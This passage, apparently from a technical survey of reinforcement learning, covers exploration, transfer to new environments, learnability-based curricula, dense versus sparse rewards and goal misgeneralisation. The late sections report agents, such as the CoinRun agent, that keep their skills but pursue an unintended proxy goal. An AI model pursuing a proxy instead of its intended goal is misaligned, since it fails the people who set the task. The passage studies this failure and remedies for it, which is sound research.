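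The evidence that reinforcement learning teaches new abilities is stronger in tasks where the model has to act, see what happens and act again. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. A model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems solved 73.

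The numbers are small. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. If we include the questions that needed two independent searches, it gained ten and lost two, which would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The contrast with imitation is clearer, since reinforcement learning solved nine sequential questions that imitation didn't, and the reverse happened once. Zhai and colleagues also found no change on mathematics problems, but the training included no mathematics, so that result is little evidence of what mathematical training would do.

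Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained models stayed ahead on four interactive benchmarks as the number of attempts increased. Training had mainly improved the models' recovery from errors, and their individual actions were otherwise no better. In the same situations, the trained model chose the better action 46.8% of the time on a coding task and 42.8% of the time on FrozenLake, a grid-world game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

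The original model also assigned the trained model's actions nearly as high a probability as its own. Over whole successful attempts, though, the trained model's responses were far more probable under the trained model than under the original. Many slightly unusual steps can add up to a sequence that the original model would practically never produce. Some of the difference in probability may come only from wording, since the calculation included all of the model's reasoning text.

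*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument about new abilities. It proposes that training makes the model more accurate on simple sub-tasks it can already solve, which lets it combine them into solutions it couldn't produce before. In the ten-decision example, raising the accuracy of each decision from 50% to 90% raises the success rate from 0.1% to 35%. The original model would have only a 6% chance of solving the problem in 64 attempts, so on a pass@64 test the trained model would usually appear to have gained a new ability. With several thousand attempts, the original model would usually solve the problem too, and training would appear only to have improved the odds. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts a model should get before we say it can't do something.

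The star-graph result is hard to describe as only better odds of success, because the model went from no observed successes to solving the task. But it got there through easier tasks on which it sometimes succeeded, which both camps can accept. None of these experiments used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, so they don't set a limit on what models can discover in larger training runs.

### Crediting the steps of failed attempts

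If the outcomes are all the same, a trainer can try to score individual steps instead. This only works if the scores contain information that the outcomes don't. VinePPO, one of the methods Prakash and Buvanesh tested, has the model attempt the rest of the task several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, then scores the step by the difference in success rates. On the large graphs every continuation failed, so both rates were zero and so was the step's score.

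Another method has a different model, called a prover, write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the large graphs. These gave non-zero credit about half the time or more, but the learner still never solved the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too different from the learner. A step that helps a capable prover may be useless to a model that doesn't know how to continue from it.

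Fan and colleagues took their scores from a general-purpose decision model, which answers yes/no questions with probabilities. For each step $k$ of attempt $i$, they asked whether it had made progress towards completing the task. They then standardised the answer $p_{i,k}$ against all the steps in the group and added it to the usual advantage:

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + w\,\frac{p_{i,k}-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

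Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's step scores, and $w$ is the weight of the new term. The minimum of 0.1 prevents the formula from magnifying tiny differences. In a group where all eight attempts failed, opening the fridge and picking up a potato scored highly, while actions that had no effect scored near zero.

After 150 iterations, the success rate on ALFWorld was 90.0%, compared with 66.3% for GRPO alone. On WebShop it was 72.2%, compared with 59.1%. GiGPO, which assigns step-level credit by comparing attempts that pass through the same state, reached 86.3% on ALFWorld and 66.1% on WebShop. GiGPO's credit still comes from outcomes, so it can't help when all the attempts fail.

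The results depended on the quality of the scores. Fan and colleagues tried replacing the decision model with a simple rule against invalid, repeated or ineffective actions. In single runs, success on ALFWorld after 60 iterations was 11.4% with the rule and 37.1% with plain GRPO. The rule allowed the agent to keep looking around and checking its inventory, actions that have an effect but rarely help. On WebShop, even the decision model's scores were misleading at first. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so buying scored poorly and searching scored well, and training taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each purchase only with other purchases.

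In effect, the decision model supplies a second reward based on knowledge from its own training. This helps when outcomes are uninformative, but incorrect judgements can teach the agent the wrong thing. The experiments don't show whether step scores could get learning started in an agent that never succeeds, since the untrained agent already succeeded occasionally on both benchmarks. Progress is also easier to recognise in a kitchen than in a large software project, where a sensible-looking edit may have nothing to do with the bug.

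### Altered tasks and unfamiliar environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with GRPO in one of five text environments and tested them in all five (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*). The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training environment | Same environment | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
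| WebShop (shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (search questions) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, while training on WebShop raised the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 79.2. Transfer within an environment was much stronger. A model trained only on easy WebShop tasks improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones. Fan and colleagues' plain GRPO agent did almost as well in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms (63.7%) as in familiar ones (66.3%). The agents seem to have learned behavior that depends heavily on the environment's rules and available actions, and much less on the particular task.

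*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a 2026 study, attributes some of the variation to the training environment. It reports that agents transfer better after training in environments that provide richer information about the current state and require more complex planning. Xi and colleagues also found that training agents on several environments, one after another, improved their performance in the new ones while they forgot little about the old ones.

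Smaller changes can also hurt performance. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), Lv, Wu and colleagues trained a model to use software tools, then tested it after replacing tool names with random identifiers, changing the format of the results and redefining what some tools did. For example, a tool that had multiplied by 0.5 now multiplied by 0.1. Agents trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation had both scored near-perfectly with the original tools, and both got worse after the changes. The imitation-trained agent relied too much on familiar names and sequences of calls. The agent trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, made better use of the tools' descriptions but had trouble recognising when a task had become impossible. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which had only encouraged it to complete tasks.

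Even a tighter limit on the number of turns can remove the benefit of training. In multi-turn experiments by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, the trained models' lead shrank under tight limits and reversed on some tasks. This makes sense if their main advantage was recovering from mistakes. Varying the limit during training made the improvement more reliable.

Some benefits carry over to other subjects. All 20 models in Yang's comparison had trained on competition mathematics, and most were trained on little or no physics during reinforcement learning. In the 16 whose original versions usually finished within the token limit, greater reliability added an average of 3.2 percentage points to physics scores. Physics still required writing out a derivation and giving an answer, as mathematics did, whereas moving from a grid world to a shopping site changes what the agent sees and can do.

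## How limited exploration during training hurts performance in changed environments

An agent that reliably earns a sparse reward may still have learned very little about its environment. Once it has found one route to the reward, it mostly repeats that route, so its training data contain few examples of anything else, and its value estimates away from the route are little better than guesses. This doesn't hurt performance while the task stays the same, but a new starting position, an extra wall or a slippery floor can put the agent in places where it must rely on those estimates.

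The combination lock doesn't have this problem, because its only route passes through every state. An agent that has learned to open it from the first state can also open it from the sixth. In an open grid, however, most squares lie off any given route. Suppose an agent has learned to walk along one edge of the grid and explores with the epsilon-greedy rule at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With four possible moves, each wrong move has a 2.5% probability, so the agent makes four particular wrong moves in a row only about four times in ten million tries.

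### A new starting corner

The grid-world experiment by Jiang and colleagues isolates this effect on a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is in a neighbouring corner, four moves away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of −0.04, and episodes stop after 250 moves. In the test, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight moves away, and nothing else changes.

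Both agents in the main comparison used one-step Q-learning with a discount of 0.9. One explored with the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule. The other chose the action with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\log t / N(s,a)}$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in square $s$. The researchers tried ten values of $\varepsilon$ and ten of $c$, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes for each, and reported the value with the best average test return.

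Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner, but only the count-based agent reliably found the best route from the new corner. The epsilon-greedy agent did much worse on average, and its scores varied widely between runs. The agents don't explore during the test, so one that gets stuck walking in circles continues until the time limit and scores −10, compared with 1.72 for the best route.

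The agents stored their values in a table, with a separate entry for every action in every square. They used no neural network, so poor features can't explain the failure. They also couldn't fill gaps in the table by generalising from similar squares.

The epsilon-greedy agent had trouble with the new corner even though it must have passed through it many times in 1,000 episodes. It did best with $\varepsilon = 0.9$, which makes nine moves in ten random, and an agent that moves entirely at random is as likely to reach the test corner first as the goal, because the grid is symmetric. The agent's values at the test corner were probably still inaccurate, because one-step updates carry value back slowly and the learning rate started at only 0.05 and shrank during training.

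Two further comparisons support this explanation. A policy-gradient method and Sarsa(λ), a value-based method that updates all the steps of an episode together, both did better from the new corner than epsilon-greedy Q-learning but worse than the count-based agent. Neither method keeps track of what it has tried, but Jiang and colleagues suggest that whole-episode updates reach rarely visited squares as soon as the agent has one good episode. Good transfer therefore seems to require enough visits to unfamiliar states and a way to turn those visits into accurate values.

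The researchers also changed the dynamics. The agent trained in still air on a seven-by-seven grid. In the test, a gust of wind had a 40% chance of blowing it two squares off course, while the start and goal stayed the same. The count-based agent again transferred best, though the wind made every method's results worse and more variable.

Both grids are tiny, and a random agent soon finds the goal. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that coverage affects transfer, but little evidence about tasks where the reward is extremely hard to find. On those tasks, an agent may take its entire training run to reach the goal once.

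### From counting visits to measuring uncertainty

Visit counts are of little use when the agent sees images, so Jiang and colleagues developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), which uses disagreement between predictions as a sign of unfamiliarity. It builds on QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible returns. EDE trains $M = 5$ sets of output layers, called heads, on different batches of data. Each head predicts $N = 200$ quantiles of the return, and the uncertainty about an action is the variance between heads, averaged over the quantiles:

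$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij}(s,a) - \bar\theta_j(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is head $i$'s estimate of quantile $j$, and $\bar\theta_j$ is the average over heads. If all the heads give the same quantile estimates, this variance is zero, even if those estimates range from 0 to 10. More experience wouldn't narrow that range, which may come from chance or from the agent being unable to tell which level it is in. If the heads' estimates differ, more experience should help. Exploring based on both kinds of uncertainty gave much worse results than exploring based on the disagreement between heads alone.

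The agent chooses the action with the highest value of $Q$ plus a multiple of $\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}$. Sixty-four copies of the agent collect data in parallel, each with a different multiple. With the published settings, the multiples range from 18 to about 0.5, so some copies keep exploring after others have settled on a good route.

The main test was Procgen's 16 games, which generate their levels randomly. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, then played levels from the game's full range. EDE's median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, and its average was close to that of IDAAC, the best policy-based method at the time. In Crafter, which generates a new world for every episode, EDE scored 11.7% after a million steps. The same learner with its original exploration scored 4.3%, the model-based DreamerV2 scored 10.0%, and LSTM-SPCNN, a specialised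 network, scored 12.1%.

These results made EDE the leading value-based method on both benchmarks in 2023, but they don't all show better transfer. The table compares EDE's and PPO's average scores in four Procgen games.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, test levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
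| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

In Bigfish, EDE outscores PPO by 18.3 points on the training levels and 18.4 on the test levels, so it learned the game much better but has almost the same generalisation gap. In Heist, the two did equally well in training, but EDE transferred worse. In Miner, EDE barely learned the game, so its small gap isn't evidence that it generalises well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that better exploration may help both by improving training performance and by preparing the agent for unfamiliar states. When they compared seven earlier algorithms, those with higher training scores also tended to have higher test scores in many of the games. They note that value-based methods still do poorly in Miner, Heist and two other games that require planning far ahead.

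### Coverage with accurate values

Later work separated the effect of exploring more from the effect of learning accurate values. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) calls a state reachable if some policy could visit it during training. The test corner in the five-by-five grid is reachable, so visiting it in training helps, as expected. A level with a different layout or background is unreachable, so exploration can't add it to the training data. As *Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier paper on the same method, points out, an agent could act perfectly in every reachable state and still do arbitrarily badly in unreachable ones.

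Exploration can still help indirectly, by removing misleading patterns from the data. Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate this with a small cross-shaped world, where the agent starts at one of the four ends and has to move to the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own starting end and background colour. If the agent sees only the best route in each version, each colour always appears with the same correct move, so the agent can choose its move by colour. If it visits all four ends in every version, each colour appears with every move, and only position predicts the right one. PPO solved all four training versions but failed with a new background colour. When it also trained from the other ends, it handled the new colour.

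The extra states help less if the agent learns the wrong values for them. When an agent explores, it often takes an action it wouldn't normally choose, and its learning target then depends on a value estimate for a next action it has rarely tried. To avoid this, the Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a random number of steps under a separate policy that explores and ignores the reward. The main agent then takes over, treats its current state as the start of the episode and tries to reach the goal. It trains only on what happens after it takes over, so it learns from complete attempts rather than from brief exploratory deviations.

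Weltevrede and colleagues compared these methods in Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by narrow doorways. The agent trained on 200 layouts and was tested on 200 unreachable ones, with 20 runs per method. Adding random transitions to a DQN agent's replay buffer improved its test results slightly but made its values less accurate. Explore-Go improved both test results and accuracy, even though the agent trained on less data from the same number of steps. EDE's technique of running copies with different amounts of exploration covered more states and actions than Explore-Go, but it produced less accurate values and transferred worse. Increasing the exploration bonus of an ordinary DQN agent had much the same effect.

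These results are consistent with those from the five-by-five grid, where visiting states often wasn't enough without accurate values. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't fully isolate the role of accuracy, because the methods also differ in which states they visit. Explore-Go also improved transfer for Soft Actor-Critic on two simulated control tasks, turning a hinged object and reaching a target with an arm. Most of the tests involved reaching a particular state. If the reward is so rare that the agent almost never reaches it from its new starting points, Explore-Go can't supply accurate values for those points either.

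### Levels the agent never solves

Sparse rewards also limit which levels an agent learns from. It learns mainly from levels it sometimes solves. Levels it never solves take up training time without giving any reward to learn from, and it has little left to learn from those it always solves. The agent may therefore practise on 200 levels but in effect learn only from the easy ones. Its skills then depend on what those levels have in common, such as a short path to the goal.

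Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use a measure called learnability, which they take from a 2023 paper by Tzannetos and colleagues. If the agent succeeds on a level with probability $p$, then

$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p)$$

The first factor in $p(1-p)$ is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. The product is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and highest at $p = 0.5$. It is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, where one parameter $\theta$ controls the success rate through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the slope $dp/d\theta$ is $p(1-p)$.

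Suppose an agent has 200 training levels. It never solves 120 of them, solves 30 a fifth of the time, and almost always solves the other 50. The last two columns show how often it would practise on each group if it chose levels at random or in proportion to their learnability.

| Levels | Success rate | Learnability of each | Share of practice at random | Share of practice by learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
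| 120 unsolved | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| 30 sometimes solved | 0.20 | 0.16 | 15% | 71% |
| 50 nearly mastered | 0.96 | 0.038 | 25% | 29% |

When levels are chosen at random, 89% of the agent's successes come from the nearly mastered levels and 11% from the 30 intermediate ones. Choosing levels by learnability raises the intermediate levels' share to 34%. As the agent masters those, it may begin to solve some of the unsolved levels, just as a language model learned to find its way through large graphs by practising on smaller ones.

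Unsolved levels also make transfer harder to measure. If researchers report an agent's training score on only the levels it has solved, its score will drop sharply on new levels of the same difficulty even if it transfers perfectly. The average over all 200 training levels would show that most of this drop comes from failures already present in training.

### Choosing levels by learnability

Before learnability, the leading methods tried to choose levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. In principle this is a good choice, because impossible and mastered levels both have zero regret. But calculating regret requires the best possible policy for each level, so practical methods approximate regret instead. One approximation, positive value loss, averages how far outcomes exceeded the critic's predictions. Another, MaxMC, compares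 the critic's predictions with the agent's highest return so far on that level.

Rutherford and colleagues tested both approximations on JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot with a laser range sensor drives to a goal. They collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC was unrelated to learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, but it was so noisy that mastered levels often got high scores. Both methods therefore spent much of their training on levels the agent could already solve. The researchers suspect that the critic is the cause, because the robot sees only part of its surroundings, which makes its return hard to predict.

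Their alternative is Sampling For Learnability. With the default settings, it generates 5,000 random levels, has the agent attempt them, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half the practice levels come from this set and half are new random levels. Then it builds a new set, because the agent's success rates have changed. The agent learns with PPO.

Because an average might hide weaknesses, the researchers generated 10,000 new solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on every one. They then reran each agent on the levels where it had done worst, so that bad luck in the first round wouldn't count against it. On JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates over the full set, but the agent trained on levels chosen for learnability did better on its worst levels. It also did better on its worst levels in Minigrid, a set of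 grid mazes, although most methods scored about the same on Minigrid levels designed by hand. On JaxNav with several robots, the earlier methods did no better than choosing levels at random, and choosing them for learnability worked better than all of these.

A version with access to each level's true solvability helps explain the result. It scored solvable levels by $1-p$, which is close to their true regret, and did as well as learnability on JaxNav. The same score did badly when the generator could also produce impossible levels, because those levels get the highest score. Learnability gives impossible levels a score of zero without requiring information about which levels are possible, but it also gives zero to possible levels that are too hard for now.

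Learnability therefore can't help an agent that fails on every level. It can also miss levels that the agent has just begun to solve. If the true success rate is 2%, there is an 82% chance that all ten of ten attempts will fail and the level will look unsolvable. Rutherford and colleagues add that their method needs a fast simulator, results that are either success or failure, and a generator that produces enough usable levels.

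Other researchers have since used the measure. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels with it, citing the weak link between the regret approximations and learnability. *TRACED* (2025) instead keeps regret as the target and tries to approximate it more accurately.

### Whether dense rewards transfer worse

*Exploring Exploration* (2020) argues that adding intermediate rewards to a sparse-reward task can hurt transfer, because a trail of rewards gives the agent no reason to look anywhere else. The paper describes a maze experiment to test this with children. One group finds rewards along the way to the goal, and another finds a reward only at the goal. After a second phase, the researchers block the path that had the rewards. They expected the first group to take longer to find another way. In the early data, children were less likely to explore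 an area with dense rewards, but this didn't hurt them once the path was blocked.

It may matter what the dense reward measures. A reward for visiting particular squares ties the agent to one layout, while a reward for getting closer to an object can apply wherever the object is. Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-VLA*, use a reward of the second kind to train a robot policy that has already learned from images, language and demonstrations. While the robot is reaching for an object, its reward at each step is

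$$r_t = \lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$$

where $d_t$ is the distance from the gripper to the object, as a fraction of the distance at the start. The sum of these rewards depends only on the first and last distances, so the robot can't earn more by taking a particular path or moving back and forth. Similar terms reward it for carrying the object to its destination and then moving away. Pan and colleagues blame sparse rewards for some of the damage that reinforcement learning does to such policies when the camera angle or the clutter changes, because the policy overfits to a few successful trajectories. Together with added spatial features and a new exploration rule, their dense reward improved performance in arrangements the robot hadn't trained on.

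Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive comparison of the two kinds of reward in *From Sparse to Dense*. They trained agents with only a sparse reward, with an added reward for approaching the goal, or with a switch from one to the other early in training. The added reward had the standard form that leaves the best policy unchanged. They used Soft Actor-Critic for the first three tasks in the table and PPO with a first-person view for the mazes. For the two columns with a switch, the table gives the best score from the three switching times they tried.

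| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 142.5 | 139.7 | 168.9 | 142.4 |
| Cart and pole with a target | 0.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 1.6 |
| Six-joint arm reaching a target | 0 | 64.2 | 94.2 | 0 |
| Cross-shaped maze, goal 0 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 64.0 |
| Cross-shaped maze, goal 1 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 57.3 |
| Cross-shaped maze, goal 2 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 57.3 |

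The cross-shaped maze is the best test of transfer here. The researchers trained the agent on two of the three goals, then tested it on all three. Dense rewards did at least as well as sparse ones at every goal, which counts against the idea that dense rewards harm transfer. Starting with sparse rewards and then adding dense ones did best. The same order worked best for agents trained with another algorithm, A3C, in a navigation task with new wall textures.

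Park, Yang and colleagues think the sparse phase helps because the agent explores more freely before the extra rewards begin to guide it. Plots of the agents' paths in a second maze fit this explanation, since the paths were more varied under sparse rewards and more direct under dense ones. The advantage of switching is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the switching column reports the best result from three switching times. In the landing task, one of the other two times averaged only 63.4, with huge variation between runs.

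They also argue that the switch leads to flatter minima, network settings where small changes to the weights don't increase the loss much, and that flatter minima generalise better. The arm task results fit this account poorly. By their measure, the agent with only sparse rewards had the flattest minimum, but it never reached the target. They attribute the flatness to a lack of learning. Whatever the reason, flatness alone can't identify an agent that will transfer well.

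The evidence of harm is better when the reward changes. *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) trained teams of simulated robots with either dense or sparse rewards, then scored them all under the sparse reward. The teams trained on dense rewards did worse with every algorithm. The scoring changed but the layout did not, so the most likely explanation is that these teams had learned to collect intermediate rewards that no longer counted.

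In another comparison, this time with language models, giving partial credit during training didn't make transfer to a different task worse. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), models learned to put the pieces of a long document back in order and were then tested on RULER, a general test of working with long texts. With a Llama model, giving partial credit and rewarding only a perfect order worked about equally well. With a Qwen model, rewarding only a perfect order worked much worse, perhaps because successes were too rare for stable training.

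Changing the training environment can be a better option than adding rewards. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studied agents that were never reset to a starting position and earned 100 points for each task they completed. On every task, agents trained in an environment altered to make learning easier did better in the test environment than agents given extra rewards for approaching the goal or reaching milestones. Badly chosen extra rewards can change which policy is best, and the paper argues that good ones become harder to design as tasks become more complex. Altering the environment leaves the goal unchanged, but it is harder to do in a physical setting such as a warehouse than in a simulator.

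## Ambiguity about the goal and the environment

An agent that explores widely, learns accurate values and succeeds on every training level can still fail on a new one when its training experience fits more than one explanation. If the reward always lies at the end of a corridor, an agent that seeks the reward and an agent that seeks the end of the corridor earn the same score, and more training in that corridor won't change this.

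### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always against the right-hand wall. The levels varied in other ways, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. They learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to a random accessible place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to illustrate the problem.

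Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it had a different goal. An agent that got stuck or fell into a pit would show a failure of capability instead. To separate the two formally, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

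The first averages over goals $R$ that an agent might be pursuing, and the second over fixed policies $d$ with no particular goal. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. Goal misgeneralisation means the first explanation fits better but the reward is low. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck after starting in a new place. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

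That omission matters in CoinRun, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent for 200 million steps with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between three rightward moves. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and obstacles. In one level, it kept jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead used as their baseline the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, so they may not have ignored it completely.

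The actor and the critic had also learned different things. The critic gave high values to images from the end of the level, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was present. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it all 114 times. The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to value the wall, both of which led to the coin in training. Correcting the critic alone might therefore not correct the behaviour.

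### Training levels that separate the explanations

The most direct remedy is to train on some levels where the explanations lead to different results. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the test. The remedy was less effective in a maze where the goal was cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location.

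*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few training levels with the cheese away from the corner may not be enough. Suppose the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and only 1% of training levels are of this kind. An agent that always goes to the corner then averages at most 0.01 below the best possible return. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible return, it can stop with this agent. In a test where the cheese is never in the corner, the agent's return could be 0.

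An alternative is to minimise the agent's worst expected regret over all the levels available in training. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is not where the agent goes, so a procedure that searches for high-regret levels should find these and use them more often. If the agent can see the whole level and gets within 0.02 of the lowest possible worst-case regret, it will score within 0.02 of the best possible on any mixture of these levels, including the test mixture.

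The experiments partly support this. When training levels were drawn at random, PPO agents in two of three grid-world tasks pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third task, 1% was enough. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all the regret-based methods also succeeded at 1%. The strongest version succeeded in every task even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals, but it relied on a program that calculated each level's best possible return exactly.

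Without that program, the method estimated regret from the agent's highest return so far on the level, much as MaxMC does. An agent that has never reached the cheese by accident then appears to have no regret. With this estimate, the most flexible regret-based method did worse than ordinary training in one task where the agent was unlikely to get high returns by chance. Choosing levels by learnability should have a similar weakness, because a level where the agent always runs to the corner and never gets the cheese would score zero.

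Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after training. Their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and a proprietary algorithm produced two candidate reward functions. One matched reaching the coin and the other matched reaching the end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at two example images. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. Without the person's choice, it maximised the average of the two functions and got the coin in 65.42%. Both versions had access to levels like those in the test, which most agents in this field don't have.

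### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

If no levels are available to separate the possible explanations, it would help to know which one the agent is likely to adopt. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Some agents trained on only one object, while others then trained on a second. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which object it reached first.

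The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second one. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have. A model with 57 fitted parameters predicted much of this from the training history, and it could do so for two-stage training even when it was fitted only to single-stage agents.

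The preference for shape doesn't always hold. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and one training run per history.

A person can sometimes find the problem by reading the policy, although this is much harder with large neural networks. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose policies are decision trees. In a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved, the tree showed that the agent hadn't learned the general task. When the researchers then moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. By the CoinRun study's definition, this looks more like a failure of capability than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

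### How far a denser reward would help

If the CoinRun agent also received a small reward for each step towards the coin, it might learn faster, but both explanations would still fit its rewards. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so a step towards it is also a step towards the end of the level. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents lost 0.1 reward for every step before they reached the goal. This encouraged short routes, but the penalty was the same whether an agent followed the goal's shape or its colour.

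A denser reward helps once the coin lies elsewhere. If the coin is halfway along the level, an agent that runs past it starts losing reward immediately, instead of only missing the 10 points. Denser rewards could therefore make each level that separates the possible goals more informative, but they can't replace those levels.

Extra rewards can also make a wrong goal more attractive. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to collect keys and use them to open chests, rewarding them only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents often collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. This is possibly because keys provided a more frequent sign of progress than chests did. Rewarding the agent for each key would probably strengthen this habit, while rewarding it for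 approaching a chest it can open might weaken it. Langosco and colleagues tested neither reward.

### When a new level hides information

Even when an agent's goal is clear, how to reach it in a new environment can be uncertain. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map of the training zoos perfectly, so standard training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

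The researchers demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. The agent has up to 20 guesses to name the item in a picture and loses a point for each wrong one. To rule out poor exploration, they filled the replay buffer with every possible guess for every training picture. A DQN agent still did badly on some new pictures because it repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. Two variants started with the agent's best guess, then either guessed at random or tried the remaining labels from most to least probable. Both did better than the DQN agent on new pictures, although training performance was the same.

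Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see everything that determines what happens next. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the agent's training experience and $P(\mathcal{M}|\mathcal{D})$ the probability that an environment $\mathcal{M}$ is the true one, given that experience. Each test episode then works as if someone had drawn $\mathcal{M}$ from this distribution without telling the agent the result. The expected test return of a policy is

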